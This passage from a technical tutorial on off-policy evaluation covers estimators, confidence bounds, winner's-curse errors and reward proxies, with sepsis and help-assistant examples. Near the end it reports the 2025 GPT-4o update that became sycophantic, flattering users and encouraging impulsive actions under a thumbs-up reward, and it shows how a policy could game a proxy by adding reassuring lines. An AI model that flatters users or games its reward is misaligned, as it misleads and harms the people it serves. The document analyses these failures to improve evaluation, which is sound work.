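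The choice of reward therefore affects how precisely a policy's score can be estimated, as well as what the score means. If the only reward is survival at the end of a hospital stay, the per-decision version is no better than the plain one. The score is easier to estimate with a reward for each hour of stable blood pressure, although that reward may be a worse measure of what doctors want.

### Fitted Q evaluation

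Fitted Q evaluation avoids importance weights by learning the target policy's Q-function. It starts with Q at zero and, for every logged step, computes:

y = r + γ · Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) · Q(s′, a′)

It then fits a new Q to predict y from the state and action, and repeats. This resembles Q-learning, except that it averages over the target policy's actions instead of taking the maximum. Each round extends the estimate one step further into the future. In the two-step version of the help assistant, γ is 0.9 and an answer after clarification succeeds 70% of the time. The first round gives 0.70 for that answer and 0 for asking, and the second gives 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63 for asking. After enough rounds to cover an episode, the policy's estimated value is the average Q-value of its actions in the logged starting states.

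The method works without the logging probabilities, but it needs a function that can represent the true Q-values, a state that contains everything relevant to what happens next, and data on the actions that the target policy would take.

Every new reward requires a new fit because r is part of y, and every new policy requires one too. Evaluating 20 policies under 20 rewards takes 400 fits. If all the rewards are weighted sums of a few features, an analyst can instead estimate each policy's successor features (the expected feature totals, introduced in the previous section). With three features, that takes 60 fits, and each entry in the table is then a weighted sum of three estimates. Suppose a reward gives 1 point for a solved problem and 2 for a thumbs-up, and subtracts 0.05 for each message. The policy that always asks scores 0.70 + 0.06 − 0.25 = 0.51, and the policy that always answers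 scores 0.60 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.60.

Another option is to learn a model of the transitions, simulate each policy in it and score the simulated episodes. The same model can be used for every policy, and each policy's simulated episodes can be scored under any reward that depends only on what the model simulates. But small errors build up over a simulated episode. When Gottesman and colleagues tried this on the hospital records, with 100 points for survival and −100 for death, their learned policy had an estimated value of about 70, while the doctors' policy was worth about 30. With the discounting they used, a value of 70 would require that no patient died and that stays were about half as long.

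### Combining weights with a Q-function

Doubly robust estimation uses a Q-function for a first guess and importance weights to correct it. For a single decision:

value ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ [ Q̂(sᵢ, π) + wᵢ · ( rᵢ − Q̂(sᵢ, aᵢ) ) ]

Q̂(sᵢ, π) is the estimated value of following the target policy in state sᵢ. Suppose an analyst wrongly estimates that asking solves 65% of problems. At that rate, the 200 "ask" conversations would have produced 130 successes, but they produced 140. The correction is 5 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.05, which brings the estimate to 0.70. The standard error is 0.033, compared with 0.055 for plain importance sampling, because the weights multiply only the difference between the actual outcome and the analyst's estimate.

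The name comes from the fact that the estimate converges on the true value if either the weights or the Q-function is correct. For longer episodes, the same correction applies at every step:

value ≈ average of [ V̂(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ · ρ₀:ₜ · ( rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

V̂(s) is the value of state s according to Q̂, and each term in the sum measures how far a logged step departed from Q̂'s prediction. Thomas and Brunskill extended the method in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* and reported squared errors often orders of magnitude lower than those of earlier estimators. With a new reward, the analyst can keep the weights but has to refit Q̂.

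### Ratios of visits

Products of ratios grow out of control because they track whole sequences. An alternative is to ask only how often each policy visits each state and action. If d(s, a) is the discounted share of a policy's time spent taking action a in state s, then:

w(s, a) = d_target(s, a) / d_log(s, a)

value = average over the log of w(s, a) · r(s, a), divided by (1 − γ)

If actions in the 20-step example have no influence on which states come next, the ratio is 1.25 for every matching step and 0 for the others, however long the episode is. The estimate can then use about 16,000 of the 20,000 logged steps, whereas importance sampling over whole episodes can use only 12 episodes. In real problems, the amount of usable data falls somewhere between the two. Unlike episode-level importance sampling, the method relies on the state containing everything relevant.

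The analyst has to estimate the ratios, and can do so from a balance condition: the target policy's visits to any state come either from episodes that start there or from earlier steps that lead there. For any function f of state and action:

E[ w(s, a) · f(s, a) ] = (1 − γ) · E[ f(s₀, a₀) ] + γ · E[ w(s, a) · f(s′, a′) ]

The averages containing w are over logged steps, s₀ is a starting state, and the target policy chooses a₀ and a′. *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Uehara, Huang and Jiang, 2019) presents a method that searches for ratios satisfying conditions of this kind for a whole set of functions f. The method doesn't require knowing the logging policy. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) restates the equation of a 2018 algorithm that estimates ratios for states alone and therefore needs the logging policy's action probabilities.

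The condition doesn't include a reward, so the same ratios can be used with any reward. The estimated value for a reward is correct when the condition holds with f set to that reward's Q-function. If the set of functions includes the Q-function for one candidate reward but not another, the same ratios can be accurate for the first and misleading for the second. Exact ratios average 1 over the log, so their average provides a simple check. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* showed that an FB model supplies approximate ratios for all its policies without a new search.

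The methods differ in how much an analyst can keep when the reward changes:

| Method | Keep | Redo for each reward |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, all versions | Each policy's weights | Weighted average |
| Visit ratios | Each policy's ratios | Weighted average |
| Transition model | The model and each policy's simulated episodes | Scoring the episodes |
| Successor features | Each policy's feature totals | Weighted sum |
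| Doubly robust estimation | Each policy's weights | Q-function |
| Fitted Q evaluation | Nothing | Q-function |

### A lower bound on the value

Before replacing a working policy, a company or hospital may want a value that the new one is very likely to exceed. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, proposed a method for computing such a bound from logged episodes, because running a bad policy can be costly or dangerous. One useful tool is the empirical Bernstein bound, which Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, derived with improved constants. Applied to the weighted rewards wᵢRᵢ, it is:

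lower bound = mean − √( 2V · ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b · ln(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) )

V is the sample variance of the weighted rewards, b is the width of the range they could fall in, and δ is the accepted chance that the true value is below the bound. Unlike an interval of two standard errors, the bound holds for logs of any size and for any distribution within the range, but its margin is wider.

For "always ask" and the reward "solved", the weighted rewards are 0 or 5, so their range b is 5, and their variance V is 3.01. With δ at 0.05, the bound subtracts 0.15 for the variance and 0.04 for the range. The table compares this with an unweighted bound computed only from the conversations in which the assistant took the action being evaluated. The unweighted bound is valid here because there is one decision and its probabilities never changed.

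| Policy and reward | Estimate | Bound from all 1,000 weighted rewards | Bound from matching conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask, solved | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Always answer, solved | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Always ask, thumbs-up | 0.03 | below 0 | below 0 |
| Always answer, thumbs-up | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A cautious company that picked the policy with the higher bound would choose answering under the first method and asking under the second, even with the same log and reward. For thumbs-up, the bound on asking is useless because it isn't above 0, and no rate can be below 0.

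Long episodes make b very large. In the 20-step example, the last term alone subtracts 0.75 from a success rate that can't exceed 1. Capping the weights shrinks the range, and if rewards are never negative, capping can only lower the average, so the lower bound remains valid. If a reward includes penalties, it first needs a constant added to make every episode's total non-negative.

*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) takes a different approach: resample the logged episodes many times, refit a model to each sample, and use the spread of the resulting estimates. This needed far less data than bounds based on importance sampling, but the intervals can be wrong if the model is biased. A second version adds a doubly robust correction. None of these bounds allows for confounding or wrong logging probabilities, and each applies to one policy and one reward fixed in advance. (The next section deals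 with choosing among many.)

### How withholding treatment can score well

An earlier section described how a policy of never treating sepsis patients appeared to beat the doctors. A simplified example shows how this happens. Of 1,000 patients, 200 are mildly ill and receive no treatment, and 95% of them survive. The other 800 are severely ill and all receive treatment, and 70% of them survive. The doctors' policy therefore has a survival rate of 75%. If only 40% of the severely ill would survive without treatment, never treating anyone would have a survival rate of 51%.

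If the state leaves out severity, the analyst sees that doctors withheld treatment from 20% of patients and gives each of those patients a weight of 5. The estimated survival rate if no one is treated is 95%. The weights average exactly 1, so nothing in the calculation looks wrong.

If the state includes severity, each mild patient has a weight of 1, and no severe patient matches the policy. Plain importance sampling gives 19%, which is far too low. Self-normalised importance sampling gives 95% again, because dividing by the sum of the weights treats the 200 mild patients as if they represented everyone. Checking the average weight before using the self-normalised version would catch this error, because the average is only 0.2. A Q-function could also go wrong by extrapolating from untreated mild patients to severe ones.

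Gottesman and colleagues also found that which policy appeared best depended on the estimator. Never treating scored highest with a self-normalised per-decision estimate, while their learned policy scored highest with a doubly robust estimate that used normalised weights. They trusted neither result, because the estimates varied so much across 50 random splits of the data, and the model's overestimates had partly carried over into the doubly robust estimate. Without normalisation, the estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100.

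Some researchers avoid these estimators by plotting mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. Gottesman and colleagues got a U-shaped curve for their learned policy, with mortality lowest where the two doses agreed, but they got the same shape for a random policy and for never treating. The curve is therefore not evidence that the learned policy's recommendations were good. Sicker patients receive larger doses, and almost all the recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest doses given, so the horizontal axis mostly measured how much treatment patients had received, and thus how ill they were.

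### Which estimator ranks policies best

Tang and Wiens compared estimators on their 96 sepsis policies, whose true values they could calculate from the simulator. The simulated patients had four vital signs, and the policy chose among eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. The reward was 1 for survival and −1 for death. The held-back log contained 10,000 episodes of up to 20 steps, with treatments picked at random. They repeated the experiment with ten different datasets.

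| Estimator | Average rank correlation with true values |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.89 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Transition model | 0.66 |
| Doubly robust, using fitted Q evaluation | 0.64 |

The doubly robust estimator ranked policies less accurately than either of the methods it combines. In some runs, its top-ranked policy scored more than 0.5 below the best available, on a scale from −1 to 1. Tang and Wiens suggest limited data, randomness in the simulator and errors in the estimated logging policy as likely reasons. Every method usually placed a near-best policy in its top five.

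Fitted Q evaluation was also the slowest method, taking longer than training the policies. Tang and Wiens therefore used importance sampling to pick the 24 most promising policies and fitted Q evaluation to choose among them. The final choices were as good as or slightly better than those from running fitted Q evaluation on all 96, except when the held-back log had only 500 episodes. This two-stage approach is more attractive with many rewards, because the first stage can reuse its importance weights for every reward, but they tested only one. Their random logging policy also covered every treatment well. When they switched to a nearly optimal logging policy that rarely experimented, the choices became slightly worse.

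### Evaluating language models from logs

When the action is a whole piece of text, the importance weight is the product of the new-to-old probability ratios of every token (a word or part of a word). If a new model gives each token of a 200-token reply a probability 5% higher than the old model did, the reply's weight is about 17,000.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested how much this matters with 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They compared five versions of a language model, one deliberately unhelpful, and used GPT-5's scores as the true outcome. Self-normalised importance sampling ranked only 38% of model pairs correctly, worse than guessing. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but the share of pairs ranked correctly rose only to 47%.

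A high effective sample size therefore doesn't prove that the log covers the new model's replies. Landesberg and Narayan derive a limit on precision that no smoothing can overcome:

standard error ≥ (σ / √n) · (α / √β) · √(1 + χ²)

Here α is the share of the new model's replies in a region, β is the share of logged replies in the same region, and σ is the smallest standard deviation of outcomes there. χ² measures how differently the new and logging models write within the region. Regions containing 90% of a new model's replies contained only 19% to 49% of the logged replies. That alone raises the minimum error by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1. The reported total factors were 24 to 61, so most of the increase seems to come from differences within the region. The probabilities were also unreliable. For an exact copy of the logging model, every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size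 100%, but the effective sample size was 26%.

Their preferred method generates fresh replies by running the new language model on old prompts, which is cheap, instead of reweighting the log. They scored these replies with a cheaper AI judge and used a small sample of true outcomes to correct the judge's scale. This ordered 94% of pairs correctly, and adding importance weights to make the method doubly robust barely changed the result (94.1% against 94.4%). The same replies can be used for every reward, but each reward needs its own judge and correction. The correction can also fail for a new model. For the unhelpful model, the corrected scores were off by 0.31 on average, which the researchers detected by checking a few true outcomes for each model. Without correction, the 95% confidence intervals missed the true value in all 50 runs.

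*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) addresses the case where people have rated only an older model's replies. A standard correction adds the judge's average error on the old replies to its average score on the new ones. This fails if the judge errs differently on the two models. OTROPE gives more weight to errors on old replies that resemble new ones. Apart from some smoothing, each old reply's weight is the share of new replies for which it is the closest match in meaning. The method needs no token probabilities, and its weights don't depend on the reward. The table shows the average error in estimating how often people prefer a model's replies to its rivals', where 0.1 is an error of 10 percentage points.

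| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.273 | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Judge plus average error | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| OTROPE | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.010 |

OTROPE's results for Claude varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.077, so its advantage there is uncertain. The importance weights in this test came from a classifier, because the models' token probabilities weren't available. OTROPE also assumes that a judge makes similar errors on similar replies, and it handles only single replies.

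For agents that take many steps, such as browsing a shop's website, fresh replies aren't enough, because the website's responses are needed too. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, trained a model on logged episodes to generate those responses, then let the new agent act in it. Across six sets of agents, the rank correlation between this method's estimates and the agents' true performance averaged 0.82. Fitted Q evaluation averaged 0.10, far below its 0.89 on simulated sepsis, and doubly robust estimation averaged −0.15. The importance weights of whole episodes spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Self-normalised importance sampling averaged 0.48, but the researchers attribute its good scores to rounding errors in extremely small numbers.

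These correlations are rough because each set had only five or ten agents, and one confidence interval ran from −0.91 to 1. Most of the agents were copies of one agent with different amounts of random behaviour mixed in, so someone who knew only those amounts could probably have ranked them well.

Logged ratings can also be biased if users chose which model to talk to. Someone who likes short answers may pick a terse model and rate it highly, even if other users wouldn't. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove that a small experiment with randomly assigned models, combined with a replay of every model on stored prompts, can solve this. The experiment shows how people rate a given reply to a given prompt, and the replay shows which replies each model would write. Averaging the ratings over a model's replies gives that model's value. The large log isn't needed for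 a valid comparison, but it can reduce the error. They tried six ways of combining the sources, and none was always best. The same replies can be used for every reward, but the analyst has to refit the ratings for each one. The proof covers only single exchanges in which the reply depends on nothing but the prompt and chance.

Many of these difficulties disappear if a policy only chooses among a few options and doesn't change how the text is written. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treats the coach's choice of tool and style as the action and estimates its probability from the log. With only 23 sessions, the study evaluates single turns, not the long-term value of a policy. The help assistant stored the probability of each choice, so these probabilities don't have to be estimated. If the same language model writes the text under the old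 and new policies, the token probabilities cancel, so the weight of an "ask" conversation under "always ask" is still 5, however long the question is.

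## Statistical errors from choosing a reward after seeing results

Each confidence bound in the previous section applies to one policy and one reward fixed in advance. But an analyst who can compute a new reward in seconds rarely tries only one. If they try several on the same log and report the one under which the new policy looks best, the reported gain will usually be too large, and there may be no real gain.

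### Twenty rewards and no real effect

Suppose a new policy is exactly as good as the old one under each of 20 rewards, and the 20 estimates are independent. The analyst calls a result significant if the new policy looks better by at least 1.645 standard errors, which happens by chance 5% of the time for each reward. The chance of at least one false finding is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. On average, the most favourable reward makes the new policy look 1.87 standard errors better than it is.

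For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs in about half of the help-assistant log's conversations, the difference in rate between 200 "ask" and 800 "answer" conversations has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If asking made no difference to any of 20 such outcomes, it would still seem to improve one of them by about 7 points.

Real rewards overlap, since users are more likely to give a thumbs-up when their problem is solved. Correlated estimates tend to be too high or too low together, which leaves less room for one to stand out:

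| Correlation between any two of the 20 estimates | Chance of at least one false finding | Average excess of the best result, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 1.87 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 1.32 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 0.59 |

Trying many policies and training settings for each reward makes the problem worse. Twenty settings for each of 20 rewards give 400 results, and the best of 400 independent results looks about 3 standard errors too good. Tang and Wiens select the policy with the highest of 96 held-out estimates, so that estimate is probably too high. An unbiased estimate needs another part of the log that was not used in the choice.

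Picking the highest estimate also favours imprecise estimates, because they vary more. This may partly explain why Sun and Tang's highest-valued sepsis policies had the least supporting data.

### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general problem. When someone makes an unbiased estimate of each option's value and picks the option with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated. If all the options are equally good, the average shortfall is 0.85 standard errors with three options and 1.54 with ten.

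*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that when the option with the highest estimated value is chosen, its estimate is on average at least as high as its true value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

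The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation of three options. The correction raised the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 standard errors when the true values are one standard error apart, and from 0.05 to 0.21 when they are two standard errors apart.

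According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), some researchers measure the winner's curse by subtracting the chosen option's true value from the highest estimate, while others subtract the best option's true value. A company that wants to report its expected gain needs the first measure, which is never smaller than the second.

Smith and Winkler correct for this error by combining each estimate with a prior expectation. If true differences between policies are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ, and an estimate has standard error s, the analyst multiplies the estimate by τ²/(τ² + s²). In the help log, asking raises the solved rate by an estimated 10 points, with a standard error of 3.7. The adjusted difference is 6.5 points if τ is 5 points, and 2.3 points if τ is 2. Ben-Haim objects that the analyst may have no good source for the prior. An analyst who has tried many rewards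 can estimate τ from the spread of the results, but only if they kept the unfavourable ones.

### When one analysis is enough to mislead

Analysts can make this error without comparing results. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that a single analysis can be misleading if different data would have led the researcher to run a different one. One of their examples is a study of men's arm size and attitudes towards redistributing wealth. Among American participants, the predicted pattern wasn't significant on the full attitude scale, but it became significant after the researchers dropped two questions they considered unreliable in the United States. Gelman and Loken accept that such decisions may make perfect sense, but these ones depended on the data, so the usual calculation of significance no longer applies.

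Dropping two questions from a scale is much like dropping two terms from a reward. The choice in the help log is even simpler, because "later messages" can count as good or bad. Suppose an analyst favours asking first and looks at the averages before choosing. If asking leads to more messages, they call it engagement, and if it leads to fewer, they call it efficiency. They run a single one-sided test at the 5% level, but a difference in either direction would have counted as a success, so the chance of a false finding is 10%. Choices about which conversations to exclude, or how quickly a problem must be solved to count, can raise that chance further. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't help, because the analyst ran only one.

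### Which guarantees survive

If the analyst lists the rewards before seeing the log and reports all of them, the ordinary confidence interval for each reward is valid on its own. A claim that the new policy is better under at least one of them still needs a correction for the number of rewards.

If the analyst picks a reward from a fixed list because of its result, the ordinary confidence interval is no longer valid. Bounds that hold for all the listed rewards at once remain valid however the analyst chooses. Yin and Wang's guarantee for K listed rewards is of this kind, so it covers the policy for whichever reward the analyst picks.

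If the analyst invents a reward in response to the results, there is no fixed list of candidate rewards to correct for. Yin and Wang's guarantee for every possible reward still holds, but it requires far more data. It also bounds only the gap between the learned policy and the best one, so showing that the learned policy beats the old one requires a separate estimate.

In the 1950s, Henry Scheffé developed a method that applies to rewards that are weighted sums of a few logged outcomes. It gives confidence intervals that hold for every choice of weights at once. With three outcomes, the 95% intervals extend 2.80 standard errors either side of the estimate. This is about the same margin as a one-sided correction for 20 listed rewards, although it covers infinitely many. The intervals don't cover a reward that uses a fourth outcome. Such rewards are usually tested on data that wasn't used to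 devise them.

The remedies prevent different errors:

| Remedy | Error it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the log | Testing a reward or policy on the data that suggested it | Less data for each purpose |
| Correcting for the number of comparisons | Mistaking the luckiest result on a fixed list for a real one | Real effects are harder to detect |
| Intervals valid for all rewards at once | Reporting too narrow an interval for the chosen reward | Wider intervals |
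| Reusable holdout | Fitting new rewards to the held-out data by checking them there repeatedly | Added noise, and a need for large logs |
| Registering rewards in advance | Letting the data decide how to define success | New ideas must wait for new data |
| Reporting every reward tried | Hiding unfavourable results | Careful records, and no correction by itself |

### Splitting the log

The analyst develops rewards and policies on one part of the log and tests the final choice on the other. They should usually split the log by user, because if one user's conversations fall in both parts, that user's habits affect both and the second part is not an independent test. Splitting by period checks whether a result lasts, but regular users appear in both periods, and a seasonal change can look like a failed result. The analyst has to split the log before training a reward model on the outcomes,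 because otherwise information from the test part leaks into the reward.

The second part of the data is also a valid test only once. If the chosen reward fails there and the analyst chooses another, the test data has influenced the choice.

Splitting the data doesn't fix estimates that rely on a model of the outcomes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example without noise. With illustrative numbers, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily to 1 at a dose of 0.9, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. A straight line through the origin fits this closely, with an average squared error of 0.03. But it predicts a benefit of 0.95 at the highest dose, so the analyst picks that dose, where the true benefit is 0. A second model fitted to new data would be the same line and give the same wrong estimate.

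Another simulation placed refugees in 43 locations, with employment chances set so that no way of matching people to places could raise the overall employment rate. Model-based evaluation still produced estimated gains of around 60%, while published studies of real placements had reported 22% to 75%. One of the teams behind those studies has since produced estimates that don't depend on an outcome model, so its gains may be real, but its original method couldn't establish them. Model-based evaluation is common. Of 55 papers from one management journal that estimated a model and then optimised a decision, 53 evaluated the result with a model, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the decision.

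Importance weighting and doubly robust estimation remain valid on held-out data if the logging probabilities are known. Fitted Q evaluation ranked policies best in Tang and Wiens's tests, but it relies on a model. When episodes are short, an analyst can therefore use fitted Q evaluation to choose a policy, then report an importance-weighted estimate from data not used in any earlier step.

Fitting the outcome model on separate data is not enough to prevent optimistic estimates. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested doubly robust estimates of policies on the same data used to optimise them. The estimates were 6.9% too high on one data set and 23.6% too high on another, but two others showed no such optimism. Fitting the outcome model on separate data made the bias worse in the first case and hardly changed it in the second, because the policy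 and its evaluation still shared data.

### Correcting for the number of comparisons

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 20 rewards, the level becomes 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the new policy has to look better by 2.81 standard errors instead of 1.645. The correction works whether or not the rewards are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary when they are.

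In the help log, asking led to more solved problems than answering, by 2.7 standard errors. A difference this large in favour of asking would occur by chance with probability 0.0032. The result is significant if "solved" was one of at most 15 rewards the company tried, but not if it was one of 20. The lower bound on the improvement is 4.0 points for a single reward, 2.2 points for the best of three and just below zero for the best of 20. The data are the same in all three cases, so a reader can't judge the result without knowing how many rewards the company tried.

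The next table compares approaches for a log of this size. The figures in the second column are for a case where asking really raises the solved rate by 10 points and doesn't affect any other reward, and where the rewards are independent.

| Approach | Chance of detecting the real effect | Chance of a false finding if there are no real effects |
|---|---|---|
| "Solved" alone, chosen in advance | 86% | 5% |
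| Three rewards, corrected | 72% | 5% |
| Twenty rewards, corrected | 47% | 5% |
| Twenty rewards, best in one half tested on the other half | 32% | 5% |
| Twenty rewards, no correction | 86% | 64% |

Splitting the log does worse here than correcting for multiple comparisons, because an analyst using only half the log often chooses the wrong reward, and the other half may be too small to confirm the right one. Splitting is still the better choice when the analyst can't count the comparisons.

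Companies often compare thousands of policies on several outcomes at once. In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) studied 2,949 rules for deciding which users should get text messages. They wanted a rule that kept more users without raising costs too much, and had about 13,000 observations for choosing and testing it. With two outcomes per rule, there are 5,898 comparisons. At the 10% error level they used, a Bonferroni correction requires a margin of about 4.1 standard errors, compared with 1.28 for a single comparison.

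SNPL instead adds random noise while narrowing down the rules, so that changing any one user's record would barely affect which rules remain. The selection therefore depends little on chance patterns in the data, and the remaining rules can be tested on the full log with only a small correction. SNPL reduces this correction further by measuring how strongly the estimates are correlated and setting the margin to match. Compared with splitting and Bonferroni, SNPL raised the rate of finding an acceptable rule by up to 300%.

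The correction can also shrink when one policy is clearly best. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) uses a method that first finds the policies that could plausibly be best, then builds a confidence interval that accounts for the choice among them. If one policy is far ahead and the log is large, the interval is about as short as one without the correction.

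If no result remains significant after the correction, the sensible default is to keep the old policy. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to systems that draw N replies from a language model and send the one with the highest score. The method computes lower bounds on the improvement that hold for all candidate values of N at once, and returns to a single reply if no bound is above zero.

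An analyst can also account for the later significance test when choosing a policy. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) uses the training data to find policies likely to pass such a test on held-out data. The policy most likely to pass stays close to the logging policy, which keeps the importance weights small but also makes the expected improvement smaller.

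### A holdout for repeated questions

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a way to check many rewards on the same held-out data, even if each new reward depends on earlier answers. The analyst never sees that data directly. For each reward, an algorithm called Thresholdout compares the average in the training data with the average in the holdout. If they are close, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout average with random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times. The analyst can therefore check many more rewards than that number, provided that most of the training averages are close to the holdout averages.

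Under this protection, changing one held-out record can alter the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most e^(2B/(σn)), where B is the budget, σ is the amount of noise and n is the number of held-out records. With a budget of 10, noise of 0.02 and 20,000 held-out conversations, this limit is 1.05. With 500 conversations, half of the help log, it is 7.4, which is very weak protection.

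The method also requires each record's score to lie between 0 and 1. The weighted rewards for "always ask" run from 0 to 5, so the analyst has to divide them by 5. Noise of 0.02 in the rescaled scores becomes 10 percentage points in the estimated solved rate after multiplying back by 5, as large as the difference the company wants to measure. The reusable holdout is therefore of little use for a log of 1,000 conversations.

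### Registering and reporting

To register an analysis, the analyst records a dated plan before seeing any outcomes. A useful plan for the help log would specify the main reward, which direction counts as better, which conversations to exclude, the evaluation method, and how the analyst will choose among policies and training settings. With an old log, registration is convincing only if the people who wrote the plan hadn't already seen the results. A company can meet this condition by having someone without access to the outcomes write the plan, or by registering the plan for next month's conversations.

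Registration doesn't prevent exploration. If the analyst notices afterwards that asking works especially well for long questions, they can report this as an idea to test on new data.

Reporting every reward, policy and setting tried lets readers make their own corrections. The count still leaves out analyses that the researcher would have run if the data had looked different, which registration addresses. Full reporting also helps when a policy is truly better under one reward and worse under another. Reporting only the first result would be accurate but misleading, and more data would not fix this. For the help assistant, a fair report would include all three results: asking first solved 10 points more problems, led to three more messages per conversation and received thumbs-up 2 points less often, though the thumbs-up difference could easily be due to chance.

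## Finding out whether a reward measures what was wanted

A policy can achieve a real, accurately measured increase in reward and still produce worse results. This can happen when the reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. A proxy can correlate closely with the goal in the logged data but stop doing so once a policy learns to raise the proxy.

### How a good proxy goes bad

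Suppose the help assistant had added a reassuring line, such as "You're all set!", to a random fifth of its direct answers:

| Direct answers | Conversations | Solved | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the reassuring line | 160 | 80 (50%) | 16 (10%) |
| Without it | 640 | 400 (62.5%) | 24 (3.75%) |
| All | 800 | 480 (60%) | 40 (5%) |

Suppose also that 32 of the 40 thumbs-ups came from solved conversations. Users then pressed the button in 6.7% of solved conversations and 2.5% of unsolved ones. An analyst who compared the proxy with the goal in this way would wrongly conclude that the proxy works, and a larger log would only make the analyst more confident. The comparison is between conversations, but training compares actions. A policy trained on thumbs-up would add the line every time, which would double the thumbs-up rate from 5% to 10% and lower the solved rate from 60% to 50%.

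A proxy can also fail on behaviour that the log barely contains. Rewarding questions was reasonable for the mix of replies in the chatbot log described earlier, but not for a bot that asked a question every turn.

### A ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, three days after finishing its release. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

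OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including some involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies.

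Adding a reward, even a useful one, can change which reply scores higher overall, because it reduces the other rewards' share of the total. Suppose one reply scores 0.1 lower than another on the main reward and 0.3 higher on thumbs-up. If the main reward has a weight of 0.7 and thumbs-up has a weight of 0.3, the first reply's total is 0.02 higher.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

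The live trial was a weak check on the new reward because it relied on similar information. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained partly on thumbs data could do well on those measures whether or not it helped people. Timing was also a problem, and OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can press thumbs-up within seconds of reading encouragement to quit a job, long before finding out whether quitting was a good idea.

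OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It gave no figures and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from that reward. The failure of the tests is better documented. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release over behaviour problems even when live trials look good.

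### Mortality and severity scores on the same records

Hospital records allow a more controlled comparison, because researchers can train on the same patients with different rewards. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, did this for sepsis, using the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses described earlier. They compared three rewards:

| Reward | Every four hours | At the end |
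|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | +100 for survival, −100 for death |
| SOFA | Points lost if organ failure or blood lactate gets worse, and gained if it improves | +15 for survival, −15 for death |
| NEWS2 | Minus the patient's risk score, scaled from 0 to 1 | 0 for survival, −1 for death |

SOFA is a score for organ failure that runs from 0 to 24, and NEWS2 is an early-warning score based on vital signs. High lactate is a sign that tissues lack oxygen.

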